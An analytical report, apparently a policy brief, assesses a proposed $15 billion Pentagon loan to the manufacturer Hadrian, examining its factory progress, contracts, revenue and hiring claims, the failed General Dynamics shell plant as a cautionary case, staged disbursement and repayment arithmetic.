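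Hadrian did less well on the other promises in its July 2025 announcement. It said its new corporate headquarters would also be fully operational by January 2026, but in August 2026 it was still planning a headquarters in Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand* (2026). Hadrian also planned to "announce and scale" four to five more facilities within a year. The Alabama plant, the Texas project and two more promised Navy factories would make four, but none had reached scale when the year was up.

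The Alabama plant occupies a former railcar factory that FreightCar America closed in 2021. Navy Secretary John Phelan and several members of Congress attended the ribbon-cutting on March 20, 2026. Almost six months later, Hadrian was starting its first round of hiring and still building out a $360 million production facility there, according to *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant* (Everett, 2026). Regular production had very probably not begun.

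Hadrian expected the first components by the end of 2026 and full operation within two years of the ceremony, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Hadrian launch partnership, open facility to build submarine parts* (2026). The U.S. Navy estimates 18 to 24 months from the project's start to full-rate production. That includes time to qualify the components and satisfy SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, so a part made this month could still be far from use in a submarine. Meeting the year-end date would be a good sign about the machines, but it would give a lender little evidence that the Navy will accept the parts.

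A company can finish an expensive plant and still not make a usable product. ProPublica has reported on an Army-funded plant where General Dynamics missed eight deadlines. The plant never produced a usable shell, according to the Defense Department's inspector general, and the Army put the cost to taxpayers at $533 million. General Dynamics is one of the world's largest defense companies, so a long track record doesn't guarantee success either. Like Hadrian's project, the plant relied on new equipment that had not yet been proven at that scale.

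Articles about Hadrian's August funding round often mention its floor space. *Hadrian Secures $1.4B in Series D Funding Round* (Edwards, 2026) puts it at just under 3 million square feet across four sites, and *Hadrian raises $1.37bn at a near-$8bn defence valuation* (Dina, 2026) cites a similar figure as evidence that "the work is real." But the Alabama building accounts for 77 percent of the roughly 2.85 million square feet that Seawaves reported in March. Torrance and Mesa, the two plants with some sign of regular production, account for about 14 percent.

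As recently as December 2025, a press release from Lockheed Martin (2025) listed only Hadrian's 100,000-square-foot Torrance factory as operating. The company's floor area then grew more than 28-fold in a few months, though its output can't have grown nearly as fast.

The new plants also do different work. Contrary Research reports that Hadrian began by machining aluminum and had added steel and titanium by August 2024. The Alabama plant will also weld, fabricate and assemble. The other two Navy factories will focus on castings (molten metal poured into molds), forgings (hot metal pressed into shape) and other critical materials. A good record in Torrance is decent evidence that Hadrian can run another machining plant like Mesa, but much weaker evidence that it can run a foundry.

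### What the Navy and Army are paying for

The Navy's $900 million contract is Hadrian's largest known government contract. It supports "non-recurring engineering across three facilities," according to Defense One. That is one-time work, such as designing and setting up production lines. The contract is not an order for $900 million worth of submarine parts, and any parts the Navy or its shipbuilders bought later would presumably be separate sales.

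The full $900 million is also a commitment, and Hadrian may have received little of it. In his speech at the opening, published by the U.S. Navy, Phelan said more than $1.5 billion of capital from Hadrian "comes in first," and the Navy's money would follow, "grounded in demonstrated performance." He said the deal protected the Navy if things went badly and gave it a share of any gains, but he didn't explain how.

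Hadrian had raised a little over $700 million from private investors when Phelan spoke and had already spent some of it on other factories, so at least half of the $1.5 billion was still only planned. If the Navy followed the sequence Phelan described, it probably had little reason to pay much in the first months.

If the Navy pays only for demonstrated performance, its payment records will show which milestones Hadrian reached and when. The Pentagon can check those records before it lends, and they would be better evidence of Hadrian's progress than opening ceremonies.

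The Army award is smaller and better documented. In March 2026 the Army hired Hadrian to set up a plant at Red River Army Depot in Texarkana that will make components for weapon systems, including small drones. According to the U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (2026), the award is the first phase of the project and has an initial value of $39.2 million and a cumulative value of $80 million.

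The Army obligated the $39.2 million when it awarded the contract, according to HigherGov's *W911RQ26CA011* (2026), a copy of the federal contract record. Obligated money is legally committed to the contract, though the contractor may not have received it yet. The other $40.8 million would need further action by the Army.

Robotics Press adds the two awards up to roughly $980 million in government commitments. Only the Army's $39.2 million, or 4 percent of the total, is publicly documented as obligated. The Navy may well have obligated part of its share too, but Phelan didn't give an amount in his speech.

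Hadrian was the only bidder for the Army contract, so it didn't have to beat a rival on price or quality. The Army posted the opportunity in January and chose Hadrian in March, leaving some terms to be refined over the next 90 days. Few other companies may offer what Hadrian does, or few may have had time to prepare a bid. In August the project was still due to finish by spring 2027, according to HOT FM's *Red River Army Depot Drone Project Brings Millions in Funding, New Jobs* (2026).

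Two military services chose Hadrian, which counts in its favor. But they announced the awards within days of each other, so neither could have been responding to good results on the other's project. A second Army order after Red River opens would be much stronger evidence, because by then the Army would have seen the plant work.

### Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril

Hadrian's customers include Lockheed Martin and RTX, two of the world's largest arms makers, and Anduril, a younger weapons company, according to Axios. How much each company buys is not public, and what is known about each relationship differs.

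In December 2025, Lockheed Martin announced a memorandum of understanding under which Hadrian would install machining and inspection equipment at one of Lockheed's missile sites and make parts there. Such a memorandum usually records what two companies intend to do, without committing either to a particular order. Still, Lockheed would be letting a young supplier work inside one of its own plants. Its engineers could watch the machines every day, so a lender should take it seriously if Lockheed asked for a second installation.

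Anduril announced a partnership with Hadrian in June 2023. RTX's venture capital arm invested in Hadrian's Series B funding round, announced in early 2024. RTX gains if Hadrian grows, so its orders are slightly less independent as evidence. But an aerospace company is better placed than most investors to judge a supplier's parts.

Power told Breaking Defense in 2024 that defense made up about half of Hadrian's business. Startups were the largest group of customers, followed by the big contractors and their main suppliers. He said that 80 percent of revenue came from production contracts lasting three to seven years, and that customers usually placed large orders after trying Hadrian "once or twice."

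Long contracts would reassure a lender, since a factory with steady orders can cover its costs. But Hadrian counts 2023 as its first year of selling to customers, so even the shortest of those contracts would have started to expire only this year. The order book would now show whether the first customers renewed and whether they moved from trial orders to large ones, as Power described.

### Where the $30 million revenue figure comes from

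Articles and company profiles often give Hadrian's revenue as $30 million without citing a source. The figure comes from Power, who told Breaking Defense in August 2024 that Hadrian had booked $3 million in 2023 and was on track for ten times that in 2024. Contrary Research, which interviewed him the same month, reports the $30 million as the company's own estimate for 2024.

The number started as a forecast, made with four months left in the year. In July 2025 Power declined to tell Insinna the actual figure for 2024 but said it had met the company's projections. He also said in an interview for Sourcery's *Hadrian Raises $260M Series C* that the company had "basically 10x'd" its revenue. About $30 million is therefore a reasonable guess for 2024, but it depends entirely on Power's word. For 2025 he said only that he expected revenue to "aggressively grow," perhaps more slowly than the year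 before.

It is also unclear which twelve months Hadrian's public growth claim covers. In July 2025 the company said it had grown tenfold year over year since its Series B "12 months ago," but Breaking Defense dates the announcement of that round to February 2024, 17 months earlier.

Contrary Research reports that Hadrian's Torrance factory makes about 10,000 "unique parts" a month, but this probably counts individual pieces rather than different designs. At the estimated revenue of $30 million a year, each part would bring in roughly $250 on average, though the two figures come from different years. That is believable for a small machined component, but far too little for a separate design that someone has to program, set up and inspect.

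Even if Hadrian's revenue doubled in 2025 and again in 2026, it would sell about $120 million of parts and services a year. A $15 billion loan would be 125 times that. Hadrian has had only a few years of sales, all during a boom in defense spending, so it can't show a lender how its sales hold up in a bad year, as Wolfspeed and the other established companies that borrow from the government can.

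### Hadrian's claims about speed

According to Dina, Hadrian says it cuts lead times, the wait between order and delivery, from months to days. Hadrian's other descriptions of its speed are more modest and don't match each other very well.

In 2024 Hadrian claimed to make parts ten times faster than competitors and at half the cost. Contrary Research reports a claimed delivery time of one to three weeks, compared with four to 16 weeks at a typical machine shop, which is only four or five times faster. Hadrian's partnership with Anduril aimed to cut lead times by up to 50 percent. A plain bracket takes much less time to make than a complicated valve body, so these figures may all be accurate for different parts, and a lender would need to know which parts Hadrian was timing.

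The same problem affects uptime, the share of the time that machines are running. Hadrian told Breaking Defense in August 2024 that its robotics gave "four times the uptime." That month Power told Contrary Research that Hadrian's machines consistently ran 75 to 80 percent of the time, about two and a half times the 30 percent the company says is usual in aerospace. That would still be very good, and the exaggeration, if there is one, is no worse than in most startup marketing.

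Phelan repeated several of Hadrian's claims in his speech but didn't cite any tests. He was announcing a large contract with the company, so he had good reason to describe it favorably. Robotics Press could not establish whether Hadrian had the standard aerospace quality certifications at production scale. Hadrian probably has at least some of them, because large contractors usually require them from suppliers.

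Better evidence almost certainly exists, because large manufacturers usually score their suppliers on late deliveries and defects. Hadrian could let a lender see its scores from Lockheed, RTX and Anduril. Contrary Research reports that 40 percent of orders for rocket, satellite and drone parts arrive late or have quality problems, so even a supplier with problems on 10 percent of its orders would be much better than what customers are used to.

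### The investors and lenders who have looked inside

The strongest outside support for Hadrian comes from institutions that invested after seeing information that isn't public, and some of them have invested more than once. WCM Investment Management took part in the Series B and then co-led the August 2026 round. Accounts advised by T. Rowe Price led the previous round in January, according to The Robot Report, and invested again in August. By then they had been shareholders for about seven months, long enough to compare Hadrian's early promises for Mesa with the results.

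This is better evidence than a first investment, but existing shareholders also benefit when a new round raises the price of their shares. JPMorganChase, which anchored the August round, was not listed among the investors in the earlier rounds, so that incentive affects its decision less.

Hadrian's private lenders are a closer comparison for the Pentagon. Morgan Stanley offered the company a $150 million loan toward its $200 million Mesa factory, according to Contrary Research. The loan offer covered three quarters of the factory's cost, which suggests that the bank found Hadrian's customers and machines reasonably convincing. OSC could quickly check whether Hadrian has met its payments and the other terms of that loan.

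The Mesa loan is one percent the size of the proposed Pentagon loan, and it paid for a machining plant similar to the one Hadrian already ran. Edwards reports that the August money will support factory construction, while Dina reports that Hadrian was arranging a separate line of credit to build the factories. If private banks agree to lend, their terms will be a newer test than the Mesa loan, showing how much of a new factory's cost banks would finance and how much they expect Hadrian's shareholders to put in first.

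## Whether Hadrian could build a dozen factories and staff them

Faturechi and Davis reported that the staff asked whether Hadrian could expand and hire "fast enough." Hadrian could probably staff a dozen factories if it had most of a decade. To do so in three or four years, it would have to open plants and train people several times faster than it ever has, and it might run short of experienced managers before machine operators.

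### What slows a new factory down

A new factory needs machines, managers, workers, a building with enough electricity, and customers who have approved its parts. A company can work on all of these at once, so the slowest one usually determines when sales begin.

Hadrian saved time in Alabama by moving into the old railcar factory, which an affiliate of the investment firm AE Industrial Partners had bought by January 2024, according to the Franklin County Times' *Hadrian, Navy partnering on project* (2026). Empty buildings of 2.2 million square feet are rare. If a company has to build from scratch, automation doesn't shorten the wait for permits, construction or a large new power connection, which can take a utility years to provide.

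Machine tools are slow to arrive too. Manufacturers build many large five-axis mills to order, and buyers often wait many months for them. These mills can tilt the part or the cutting tool to reach several sides in one setup. Hadrian has some money to order early. In August 2026, it closed the $360 million line of credit it had been arranging with a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley (Hadrian, 2026). The company can borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit for machinery and other factory equipment. It's a good sign that eight financial firms arranged the deal, but $360 million is less than a third of the average $1.25 billion per factory in the Pentagon proposal.

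If automation really keeps Hadrian's mills running more than twice as long as competitors' mills, the company needs fewer of them for the same output. But it also has to buy robots and inspection equipment and get everything working together.

Military customers then have to approve the parts. The U.S. Navy's estimate of 18 to 24 months to reach full production in Alabama includes time for this. Good software can record every measurement and help prove that the parts are consistent, but the customer's engineers still decide when the evidence is sufficient. Moving a part to a new plant usually means repeating at least some of the approval. Hadrian also plans new production lines for munitions and autonomous systems over the next year, according to The Robot Report's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to accelerate U.S. defense, aerospace manufacturing* (2026), so some customers would be evaluating a product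 and a factory that are both new to them.

Hadrian would find it harder to add managers who have opened a plant before than to add machines. When it began recruiting in Alabama, its first openings were for upper management and engineers, Everett reports. If each plant needed 20 experienced leaders, a dozen would need 240. Hadrian could hire them from carmakers and aerospace companies, but they would have to learn its system. Power told Axios that Hadrian is "far ahead of the pack" in highly automated factories, and if he's right, very few outsiders have run a plant like Hadrian's.

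Automation should help most with the shortage of trained machinists, which is the problem Power founded the company to solve.

### Hadrian's hiring so far

Power plans to grow Hadrian from 700 workers to 2,000 by August 2027, a net gain of about 108 a month. If a fifth of the staff left each year, Hadrian would have to hire about 130 a month.

The most detailed evidence on Hadrian's past hiring comes from *Case Study*, by American Compass, a think tank that wants to rebuild American manufacturing. Hadrian hired 45 factory technicians from 893 applicants in 2025. By early 2026, with the Mesa plant open, it was hiring 10 to 20 a month.

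These figures cover only technicians, who seem to be a minority of the staff. Hadrian had "more than 100" of them early in the year. If it added 10 to 20 a month and nobody left, it had very roughly 170 to 240 by August, a quarter to a third of its workforce. Most of the others were presumably engineers, programmers, managers, trainers and office staff. Some of them can support many plants, so the share of technicians should rise as Hadrian grows. But the company hasn't yet shown that a factory staffed mostly by newcomers can run with only a few specialists.

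Hadrian hired one in 20 applicants in 2025, which could mean that it was very selective or that it had few openings. At that rate, it would need almost 20,000 applicants to hire 1,000 technicians.

The Alabama plant is the first big test of the August plan. According to Everett, Hadrian wants more than 100 employees there by the end of 2026 and 900 by the end of 2029, and says every employee there will own company stock. The local development authority expects 888 jobs at an average of $35.24 an hour, or about $73,000 a year for full-time work.

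Cherokee, the nearest town, has only about 1,000 residents, but people from the wider region can drive to the plant, just as many Cherokee residents already drive to Decatur or Huntsville for work. Northwest Shoals Community College intends to adjust its courses to the skills Hadrian needs, according to OODA Loop's *2B defense plant set to transform the Shoals*.

There is little public evidence of results since September. Hadrian has not published a headcount for Alabama, though the deadline for the first 100 workers is less than four weeks away. Pentagon staff could ask for the payroll to see how many people it has hired there. In November Hadrian announced a three-year partnership with the University of Alabama and Auburn University that will offer students factory visits, mentoring and hands-on work, according to Blevins (2026), in *Hadrian partners with Alabama, Auburn on 3-year Iron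 Bowl initiative*. The partnership begins in 2027, so it can't help Hadrian meet this year's target.

The Alabama hiring targets also fit poorly with the production schedule. Going from 100 workers to 900 over three years means adding about 22 a month. At that pace, the plant would have around 430 workers, about half the target, in March 2028, when Hadrian expects it to be fully operational. Hadrian may plan to hire faster at first, or the later jobs may be for additional production lines.

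Even if the Alabama factory stays on schedule, it would have fewer than 300 workers by August 2027. The Mesa factory will employ 350 once it is fully operational, and some of them are already on the payroll. So more than half of the 1,300 additional people would have to work elsewhere. Dina reports that Power wants teams in Australia, Asia and Europe by December, and Hadrian is planning more US factories. In theory, each new site makes the 2,000 target easier to reach, but it also needs managers.

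Other defense manufacturers want many of the same people. Electric Boat, the General Dynamics company that builds submarines in New England, planned to hire 8,000 workers in 2026, according to *EB to hire 8,000 this year* (Howard, 2026). It had planned 3,000 hires the year before. Few welders in Connecticut will move to Alabama, but engineers and plant managers often move for work.

### How many workers a dozen factories would need

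The simplest way to estimate the staff for a dozen factories is to multiply the staff of one plant by twelve. Using Mesa's staff produces a low estimate, and using Alabama's produces a high one. The high estimate could be even higher, because Senator Tommy Tuberville put the Alabama total between 750 and 1,500, according to the Franklin County Times.

Another method compares jobs with investment. In October 2026 Anduril, one of Hadrian's customers, announced a $3.7 billion yard in Maryland to make submarine components. The yard would create 3,100 direct jobs, according to *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026). That is about 838 jobs per billion dollars.

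| Assumption | Calculation | New jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant has Mesa's planned staff | 350 × 12 | 4,200 |
| Each plant has Alabama's planned staff | 1,000 × 12 | 12,000 |
| Each plant has Tuberville's upper figure | 1,500 × 12 | 18,000 |
| Alabama's jobs per dollar | 417 per $1 billion × 15 | 6,250 |
| Anduril's jobs per dollar | 838 per $1 billion × 15 | about 12,600 |
| Mesa's jobs per dollar | 1,750 per $1 billion × 15 | 26,250 |

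Anduril's ratio is close to the estimate of 1,000 workers per plant. Hadrian could need fewer because it has mostly machined smaller parts that robots can load and measure. Anduril plans to build large submarine modules and hull sections, which take a lot of welding and fitting.

Automation alone can't explain much of a difference between the companies, though. American Machinist's *Anduril's Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes Anduril's Maryland yard as highly automated too. Jobs per dollar also vary between Hadrian's own sites. Mesa, a $200 million investment according to Sourcery, has more than twice as many as Anduril's yard. Alabama has half as many as the yard, but only if its 1,000 jobs correspond to the whole $2.4 billion, which some accounts spread over three facilities.

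The estimate of 4,200 workers is probably too low. A $1.25 billion factory with 350 workers would have about $3.6 million invested per job, six times as much as the Mesa factory. A total of around 10,000 workers seems more likely, though a consortium could divide the hiring among several companies.

Whether that is too many depends on the schedule, which is not public. Adding 4,200 jobs over five years would mean 70 a month, a slower rate than Hadrian already plans for this year. Adding 12,000 over the same period would mean 200 a month, almost twice the rate in the August plan. Over three years, it would mean 333 a month.

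Anduril's timetable makes three years look optimistic for Hadrian. Anduril's single yard is due to open in 2030, according to *Submarine facility coming to Tradepoint expected to create 3,100 jobs* (Gardner, 2026). Anduril already has experience opening large plants, including a $1 billion factory in Ohio that began producing combat drones this year. The yard is bigger than Hadrian's average factory would be, but Hadrian would build twelve.

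### Training newcomers to do machinists' work

Hadrian is trying to solve the hiring problem by relying on newcomers. A traditional machinist apprenticeship takes about four years, but at Hadrian, Opus does much of the planning and inspection, while the newcomers load the machines, watch them and deal with problems. Many of the company's workers have switched from fields like nursing and retail, according to a 2024 Forbes report that Everett cites.

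Hadrian says on its website that Opus trains technicians "in 30 days or less," but its job advertisement for a *Training Specialist* sets a goal of having new employees working on five-axis mills within 60 to 90 days.

Both may be accurate. According to American Compass, technicians spend their first month rotating through the main stations and taking classes in reading blueprints and measuring parts, then usually move to a job under a production supervisor. A new hire could finish that introduction in 30 days and need another month or two to learn the hardest machines. Even 90 days would be far quicker than an apprenticeship, though the worker would have learned a narrower job.

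But these goals and course lengths don't show how well the training works. Better evidence would be the share of trainees still employed after a year, and how many parts they spoil compared with experienced machinists. Hadrian has had enough technicians since 2023 to calculate both.

The job advertisement also shows a limit to the approach, because it calls for training in precise manual work, done after machining, "where there is no automation potential." The Alabama plant will need welders too, and learning to weld to submarine standards takes much longer than a month. Technicians at Hadrian start at $18 to $20 an hour, according to American Compass. If starting pay is the same in Alabama, an average wage of $35.24 an hour implies that many of the 888 will be engineers or skilled tradespeople.

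Hadrian had 11 full-time trainers in early 2026, half from teaching and the rest from fields such as the military and fast food. It expected to double the team during the year. If 11 trainers can handle 20 new technicians a month, 22 could handle 40. If a dozen factories needed 12,000 people over five years, and 70 percent of them were technicians, Hadrian would have to train 140 technicians a month. At the same ratio, that would take 77 trainers.

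That is a small number for a $15 billion program, and Hadrian has shown that it can recruit trainers from outside manufacturing. Large aerospace companies already train people on this scale. One GE Aerospace program for newcomers was expected to have up to 100 graduates in 2025, and the company's advanced skills programs together were to train around 3,000 workers that year, according to GE Aerospace's *Building Futures*. But GE's trainees can learn beside experienced workers in established plants, while almost everyone in a new Hadrian factory would be new.

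### The shell factory that never made a usable shell

Hiring enough workers would not guarantee that Hadrian's factories produced anything. The General Dynamics artillery factory in Mesquite, Texas, failed even though it had a workforce, a wealthy owner and a customer with an urgent need. ProPublica pieced together how it failed from internal documents, photographs and interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House.

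In 2022 the United States needed many more 155-millimeter artillery shells for Ukraine. General Dynamics was the only American producer of their metal bodies, which it made mainly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. Firat Gezen, who ran General Dynamics' munitions business, proposed buying a production line from Repkon, a Turkish company with no previous Pentagon contracts, instead of copying the Scranton plant's methods. Repkon's machines spin the steel while squeezing it into shape, like clay on a potter's wheel. Gezen said the same equipment could make shells of several sizes, and Repkon had a line ready to sell.

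Repkon had designed that line for an older shell made from a different steel. It wouldn't let the Americans inspect its other customers' lines, citing those customers' privacy. The Army did not require General Dynamics to show that the equipment could make a complete shell to its specifications. It ordered three lines, though Gezen had proposed one. It awarded the work without competing bids and let some of it begin before the terms were final. The awards would have been worth nearly $600 million if the company had finished the project.

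The machines failed constantly after they were installed. Robot arms caught fire, dropped hot steel and smashed into other equipment. The spinning machine often cracked the shells, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them running. Five former General Dynamics employees said Repkon refused to share passwords for important equipment. So few shells passed inspection that many workers had nothing to do and brought crossword books, which managers later banned.

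In April 2024 General Dynamics failed to carry out a scheduled "first article test," which checks whether a plant can make a product to the customer's specifications. When officials and executives celebrated the factory's opening a month later, the shells on display had come from elsewhere, according to three former workers. That July the company's chief executive told investors that the first line was "running and producing as we anticipated," but six former workers said it was not producing any usable shells.

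An Army contracting officer sent a letter of concern that October, and the company missed the deadline for the first line in November. It missed the deadline for the second line in April 2025 and missed another first article test in June. The Army stopped work on two of the three lines in August. In December the government made $26.3 million in "progress payments" for the second and third lines, though neither had produced a usable shell.

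General Dynamics has said it "met or exceeded requirements," according to the Pentagon's inspector general. A company spokesperson told ProPublica that its reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances" but did not respond when asked to specify the errors. Gezen said neither the company nor the Army had done anything wrong. The Army says it could not have done formal testing before the machinery was fully installed and will recover money through discounts on later orders.

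General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines and has pledged $200 million to the project. It expects to be in production next year. It has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old startup, to add AI to the factory.

A lender to Hadrian should give little weight to opening ceremonies and only slightly more to headcount. The customer's first article test is much harder to fake, and a missed test is an early warning even if the company gives a reasonable excuse. The lender's engineers should also watch a complete production line make the actual product before anyone orders more lines like it. The Army bought three lines without knowing whether one would work. Hadrian would similarly be building a dozen plants before its largest one has shown that it can make submarine parts the Navy will accept.

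The comparison with Mesquite fails in some important ways. Hadrian develops its own software and production cells, so it is less likely to be locked out of its own machines. Customers have bought its machined parts for years, and cutting metal on a mill is far better understood than Repkon's process was at Mesquite. Mesquite is also only one bad case, and a former Army official told ProPublica that other investments in American shell production have turned out better.

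In other respects Hadrian is in a weaker position than General Dynamics, which had more than $50 billion of revenue last year and a proven older method to fall back on. If Hadrian's automation failed at a new plant, the company would need to find the skilled machinists it had planned to do without. The risk would be greatest in unfamiliar work such as filling warheads.

### Paying for one plant at a time

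The Pentagon could limit these risks by agreeing to the whole $15 billion but releasing it in stages. For example, Hadrian could first get money for two factories, at an average of $1.25 billion each. It could draw money for the next four only after both had passed their tests, and for the last six only after those four had passed theirs.

If the Pentagon lent the money in rounds and the first two factories failed, it would have $2.5 billion at risk instead of $15 billion. If problems appeared only in the second round, it would have lent $7.5 billion. It could also divide the money for each plant, paying first for the site and one production line, then for the remaining lines once a customer had approved parts from the first line.

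The tests should measure output. Useful ones would require Hadrian to pass a first article test and to ship parts at an agreed rate for several months, with few rejected. A hiring target could be one of the conditions but would be a poor main one, since Hadrian could meet it by hiring people before there was work for them. An idle plant with 888 workers at $35.24 an hour would spend about $65 million a year on wages.

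The order of the factories also matters. Hadrian would naturally want to begin with machining plants like Mesa, which it knows how to build. Their success would be weak evidence that it could build a munitions plant, so at least one of the first two factories should be the most difficult type.

The main drawback is delay. If each round took two years, about as long as the Navy allows for Alabama, the last six factories would not be in full production for six years, which may be longer than the Pentagon wants to wait for munitions. The Pentagon could save some time by releasing deposits for machines early and holding back the rest of the money until the previous plants had passed. Even if Hadrian then had to cancel the orders, the lost deposits would cost much less than unused factories.

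The Navy's contract with Anduril for submarine components, worth up to $2.9 billion, ties payments to production, and Anduril says it is taking on most of the risk of carrying out the work. A loan to Hadrian can't protect the government as well, because Hadrian needs the money before it has produced anything.

Staged payment also works only if the lender is willing to stop paying. The Pentagon would want the munitions badly, and its officials would have already announced the factories, so they would be under pressure to excuse a missed test and release the next billion. The December payments at Mesquite show how easily a failing project can keep receiving money. To make that harder, the Office of Strategic Capital could write the standard for passing each test into the loan agreement and have an independent engineer, whom Hadrian could not replace, certify each result.

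## How the loan would be repaid, and who bears the loss if it is not

The Pentagon has not published an interest rate or a repayment period for the Hadrian loan, so any estimate of the payments is only an illustration. Suppose Hadrian borrowed the disputed $15 billion all at once and repaid it in equal yearly payments over 20 years. The standard formula is:

yearly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

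If the loan were repaid in equal yearly payments over 20 years at 5 percent interest, each payment would be $15 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05^−20), or about $1.2 billion. At 7 percent, it would be about $1.4 billion.

| Interest rate and term | Yearly payment | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20 years | $1.20 billion | $24.1 billion |
| 7%, 20 years | $1.42 billion | $28.3 billion |
| 5%, 30 years | $0.98 billion | $29.3 billion |
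| 5%, 50 years | $0.82 billion | $41.1 billion |

The law allows OSC to lend for up to 50 years. A longer term would reduce the annual payment, but at 5 percent interest the payment could not fall below $750 million, the yearly interest on $15 billion.

Even the smaller of the 20-year payments is ten times Hadrian's yearly revenue, which is generously guessed at $120 million. The Navy and Army awards total $980 million, which would cover less than ten months of payments if Hadrian could put it all toward the loan. Hadrian has to spend that money on setting up production in Alabama and Texas.

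The new factories would therefore have to repay the loan themselves. If they kept 20 cents of every dollar of sales after running costs, they would need about $6 billion of sales a year, or $500 million per factory. With around 10,000 workers, they would need $600,000 of sales per worker, far more than an ordinary machine shop makes. Hadrian's automation is supposed to produce high sales per worker, so repayment depends largely on whether the automation works.

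Hadrian would also need time before the first payment, because a factory under construction earns nothing. If it paid nothing for three years while the 5 percent interest accrued, it would owe almost $17.4 billion when payments began. Repaying that over the remaining 17 years would cost about $1.5 billion a year. Drawing the money in stages would reduce the interest.

OSC seems willing to offer easy terms. In its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the Department of War told Congress that the office needs "flexibility not to charge undue cash interest" to growing suppliers. By law, OSC must charge at least the interest rate on Treasury debt of similar length, unless the defense secretary finds an investment vital to national security. Low rates and deferred payments would make Hadrian less likely to miss a payment in the early years, but they would also let it go longer without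 showing that the factories can pay for themselves.

### The Pentagon as lender and main customer

The Pentagon would probably buy most of what the factories produce, either directly or through contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Former Defense Department officials told Faturechi and Davis that this would make the company and the government dependent on each other. The government would lend Hadrian money to build the factories, and Hadrian would repay the loan with income from public contracts.

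A bank that lends to a factory loses money if nobody wants the product, so it has a strong reason to check demand before lending. The Pentagon could make a weak loan look healthy by ordering more parts.

The arrangement would also make it harder for officials to be tough with Hadrian. Canceling a late order could push the company into default on its Pentagon loan, and seizing the factories after a missed payment could interrupt the supply of missile parts. A competitor with a cheaper part would be selling to a customer with $15 billion at stake in Hadrian.

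The cost to taxpayers depends on what the Pentagon would have bought anyway. If it pays $100 for a part today and Hadrian can make the same part for $90, the Pentagon saves $10, even if Hadrian uses some of the $90 to repay the loan. But if the Pentagon pays $130 to keep Hadrian solvent, the extra $30 is a loss on the loan that appears in the budget as spending on parts. The loan could therefore cost taxpayers a lot even if Hadrian repaid it in full and on time.

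Under its 2024 procedure, OSC checks whether repayment would depend mostly on federal money as part of its eligibility review. This matters for the budget because a loan repaid with the government's own money is closer to buying a factory in installments, but the budget initially records only the expected loss.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 barred the Energy Department from using much of its new loan-guarantee money for projects that expected to sell goods or services to federal agencies, with a few exceptions. The law governing OSC contains no such rule, and a strict one would make little sense for an office that lends to military suppliers.

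Defenders of the loan can reply that lenders in project finance, who rely on the income from a single project, ordinarily accept guaranteed demand as security. Before a bank finances a power plant, it often wants a utility to sign a long contract for the electricity. The Pentagon is an unusually safe customer because it won't go bankrupt. It also wants the factories for their own sake, and might reasonably pay for some to stand partly idle in peacetime so that they could produce more in a war.

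This reply is right that a firm contract would reduce the risk of default, but it doesn't address the worry about price. A utility has no reason to overpay for electricity to rescue a bank's loan, because the two are separate businesses. At the Pentagon, officials under the same leadership would handle both the loan and the purchases.

The Pentagon also can't easily promise 20 years of orders. Congress funds most weapons a year at a time, and even multiyear contracts are much shorter than the loan in this illustration. If the wars in Ukraine and Iran ended and Congress cut munitions spending, Hadrian would owe the same payments but have fewer orders. That would hurt both its lender and its largest customer, since both depend on the same factories.

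Making Hadrian compete with other suppliers for most of its orders would help more than a guarantee, because the price would show whether the Pentagon was buying parts or subsidizing a borrower. For parts that only Hadrian made, independent cost audits would be the next best check.

### The bar on military-only technology

Dewey explains that Congress generally wanted OSC to support dual-use companies so that they wouldn't rely too heavily on government contracts. Under the U.S. Code, OSC can lend only for something that "is not a technology that solely has defense applications."

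Raw Story describes this as a ban on *projects* with only military uses, which is stricter than the law's wording. If "technology" means robotic machining, a factory that used it only for missile parts could still qualify. The loan would be much harder to justify if "technology" means a production line for filling warheads.

One Pentagon document reportedly raises the possibility that the factories could shift to commercial work. That might be enough to meet a legal requirement for a commercial application, since a mill that can cut airliner brackets already has one, even if it spends its first ten years cutting missile fins.

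However, a possible later shift to commercial work would do little to protect the lender. If the factories made only military products for the first ten years of a 20-year loan at 5 percent, Pentagon orders would have supported half the payments, and Hadrian would still owe about $9.3 billion when it started looking for commercial customers. It would probably be looking because military orders had fallen, and that would be a bad time to begin the slow process of getting an aircraft maker's approval.

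Commercial sales would protect the loan from the start. If the Pentagon cut its orders by 30 percent, a factory that sold only to the Pentagon would lose 30 percent of its sales, while one that made half its sales elsewhere would lose 15 percent. Hadrian may be able to find commercial customers, since Power said in 2024 that defense made up only about half of its business. OSC could ask for signed commercial orders before paying out the loan and require a minimum share of commercial sales by a certain year.

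Someone would have to insist on this before the loan is signed. According to PolicyRisk, Congress added a clause to OSC's law in December 2025 that makes every signed loan agreement "conclusively presumed to be issued in compliance" with the law's requirements. The clause protects borrowers, and anyone who buys the loan from OSC, against a later court ruling that the loan was improper. It would also probably make it very hard for a competitor or watchdog group to argue in court that Hadrian's factories were too military to qualify.

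### What the government would set aside for losses

Before OSC can lend, it needs money from Congress to cover the credit subsidy. Suppose Hadrian has a 20 percent chance of defaulting on the full $15 billion, and the government would recover half of what it is owed. The expected loss, which the money from Congress would cover, is 20 percent × 50 percent × $15 billion, or $1.5 billion. The Treasury would lend OSC the other $13.5 billion, and Hadrian's payments would go toward repaying the Treasury.

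The full calculation also counts fees, the timing of payments and the difference between Hadrian's interest rate and the government's. If the Treasury borrowed at 5 percent and Hadrian paid 6 percent for 20 years without defaulting, the extra interest would be worth about $1.3 billion in today's money. If OSC charged only the Treasury's rate, interest would not offset any of the expected loss.

The 10 percent loss in the example happens to match the government's estimate for OSC. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Credit Supplement* (2026) estimates the subsidy for OSC's direct loans at 9.97 percent in fiscal 2026 and 10 percent in 2027. Its estimate for the Commerce Department's loans to chipmakers is only about 3 percent.

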